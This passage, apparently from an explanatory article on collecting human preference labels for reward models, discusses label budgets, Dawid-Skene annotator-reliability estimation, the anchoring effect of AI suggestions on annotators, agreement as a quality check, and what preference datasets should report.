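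When the models were scored by distance from the average human rating, fewer items with more responses each gave better results, up to 100 responses per item. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the difference required at least 25 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) later found that resampling the data differently could reduce the responses needed per item from 100 to 40 on two measures.

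The advice reverses when the score counts only which model was closer on each item. Small errors in an item's average then rarely change which model is closer, and adding items helps more than collecting more responses per item.

Testing reward models on preference pairs is closer to this second case. Suppose that in every pair, 83.6% of people favour the same response, and a team can collect 3,000 labels to find out which of two reward models predicts the popular choice more often. Labels that go against the popular choice shrink the measured gap between the models, following the earlier formula for wrong gold labels.

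| Design | Equivalent number of pairs with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, 1 label each | about 1,350 |
| 1,000 pairs, 3 labels each | about 730 |
| 600 pairs, 5 labels each | about 520 |

Labelling each pair once works best here if minority choices are independent of the models' mistakes and new pairs cost nothing to prepare. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study that also favoured more items with single labels for training data. However, a team cannot measure how often people disagree from single labels alone, so it still needs several labels for a sample of pairs.

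Overall preferences can also be stable when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in AI responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.966 to 0.975. According to the paper, these values do not define a ceiling on human performance.

### Estimating which annotators are reliable

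A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates without an answer key:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label.
2. For each annotator, count how often they gave each label when the provisional answer was A, and how often when it was B.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item's true answer is A or B.
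4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The method therefore gives A an 80% probability of being right, although B has more votes.

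Huang and colleagues applied this procedure to preferences in July 2026, with a tie as a third answer. They then trained AI models directly on the resulting pairs, giving more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agreed. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref against an older GPT-4 model in an automatic test.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
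|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| All annotators weighted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full procedure improved 32 of 36 results across two models, two datasets and three training methods, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, just removing the labels that annotators were least confident about produced about half of the gain.

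It also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, and Huang and colleagues left these pairs out of training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding disputed pairs, not from knowing which annotators to trust. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated everyone who gave the first label for a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on.

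The procedure assumes that every pair has one true answer, so it gives low scores to people whose tastes are consistent but in the minority. It also needs many labels from each person. Most of the very low scores in MultiPref belonged to annotators who had labelled only a few pairs.

### AI suggestions to annotators

Showing annotators an AI system's answer carries the same risk of anchoring as giving them a parser's output to correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 people who marked the themes in conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccines. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had identified. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to 81–87%.

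The suggestions did not save time, but they made GPT-4 look much better, raising its score against the human labels from 0.47 to 0.79. They also changed what the data seemed to show. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

Wrong suggestions can make annotators less accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on questions with known answers. One form of assistance showed them up to three possible answers from an AI model, in random order. On questions the model got wrong by itself, the majority answer was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these effects.

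An earlier experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a gain of 17.4 points when the AI was right and no significant change when it was wrong. The size of the harm therefore varies, but neither study found that suggestions helped people correct the AI's mistakes.

None of these experiments measured how far AI suggestions sway a choice between two responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Fifty people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They did not report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

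The page showed only one response, so some people may have forgotten the wording of the one they had chosen. Even so, the result suggests people may accept a preference they are told they have. Written reasons are also less useful as a check, because people wrote convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

A safer way to help annotators is to give them facts and let them judge for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking factual claims were significantly more accurate when they saw search results and selected evidence, but not when they also saw the AI's judgment and confidence. For preference labels, a tool could report that a link is broken without saying which response is better. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes planting wrong AI labels to test whether annotators are still paying attention.

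### When higher agreement makes the data worse

The main objection to borrowing treebank practices is that rules can raise agreement by suppressing real differences. Selection can do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even filtering for consistency can change whose views prevail in ratings of harm.

Coyne argues that whether agreement is a good check depends on what annotators are there to do.

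| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a suitable check? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's standards | People who judge as the developer would | Yes |
| Report facts | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Report a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | No |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | No |

OpenAI said that its labellers were applying its researchers' preferences, so it made sense to select labellers who agreed with the researchers. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so their disagreements were not necessarily mistakes. Coyne suggests that low agreement may come partly from instructions that leave the annotator's role unclear. Someone told to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, public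 opinion or their own view.

Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. A team can then adjudicate whether a response is accurate and still keep each annotator's opinion of its style.

### Describing a response and choosing between two

People can describe responses much more consistently than they choose between them. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had five researchers label 6,501 samples from Anthropic's preference data by the human value each expressed. The seven categories included seeking information, duty and accountability, and well-being and peace. After several rounds of practice and discussion, the five independently labelled the same 200 samples, with an alpha of 0.85. If those samples had the same mix of labels as the full set, the five agreed about 89% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowd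 workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in a separate sample of the company's data.

The type of question explains only part of the difference. The five coders had also prepared together with a shared list of definitions, while the crowd workers had interpreted the task for themselves. But the coders could use definitions to answer their question, because they could name the value in a response without deciding how much it mattered.

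*PairPref* (2026) found even higher agreement on a narrow question. Two annotators judged whether a user's stated preference applied to each of 400 situations, and agreed on 99.25% of them (kappa 0.985). The researchers had revised 112 situations beforehand, which may have removed some unclear cases.

Questions like these could separately collect some of the judgments that a single preference label combines. Annotators could first record whether each response follows the instructions, contains errors or suits a stated user, and then say which they prefer. The team could apply treebank practices to the first set of answers, including rules, double annotation and adjudication. Disagreement about the final choice would then be easier to interpret, because the team would know whether the annotators had recorded the same facts about the responses.

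### What a preference dataset should report

- Whether annotators were applying the developer's rules, reporting facts or giving their own opinions
- The full guidelines, including decided cases and the dates of any changes
- How the team recruited, trained and removed annotators
- How it chose the pairs, and how many it discarded
- Every individual label, with an anonymous annotator number and the order in which the responses appeared
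- Raw and chance-corrected agreement from before any discussion or filtering (both are necessary, since two annotators in *PairPref* agreed on 199 of 200 pairs and had a kappa of 0)
- Self-agreement on repeated pairs, in the same order and swapped
- Any AI suggestions that annotators saw before they answered
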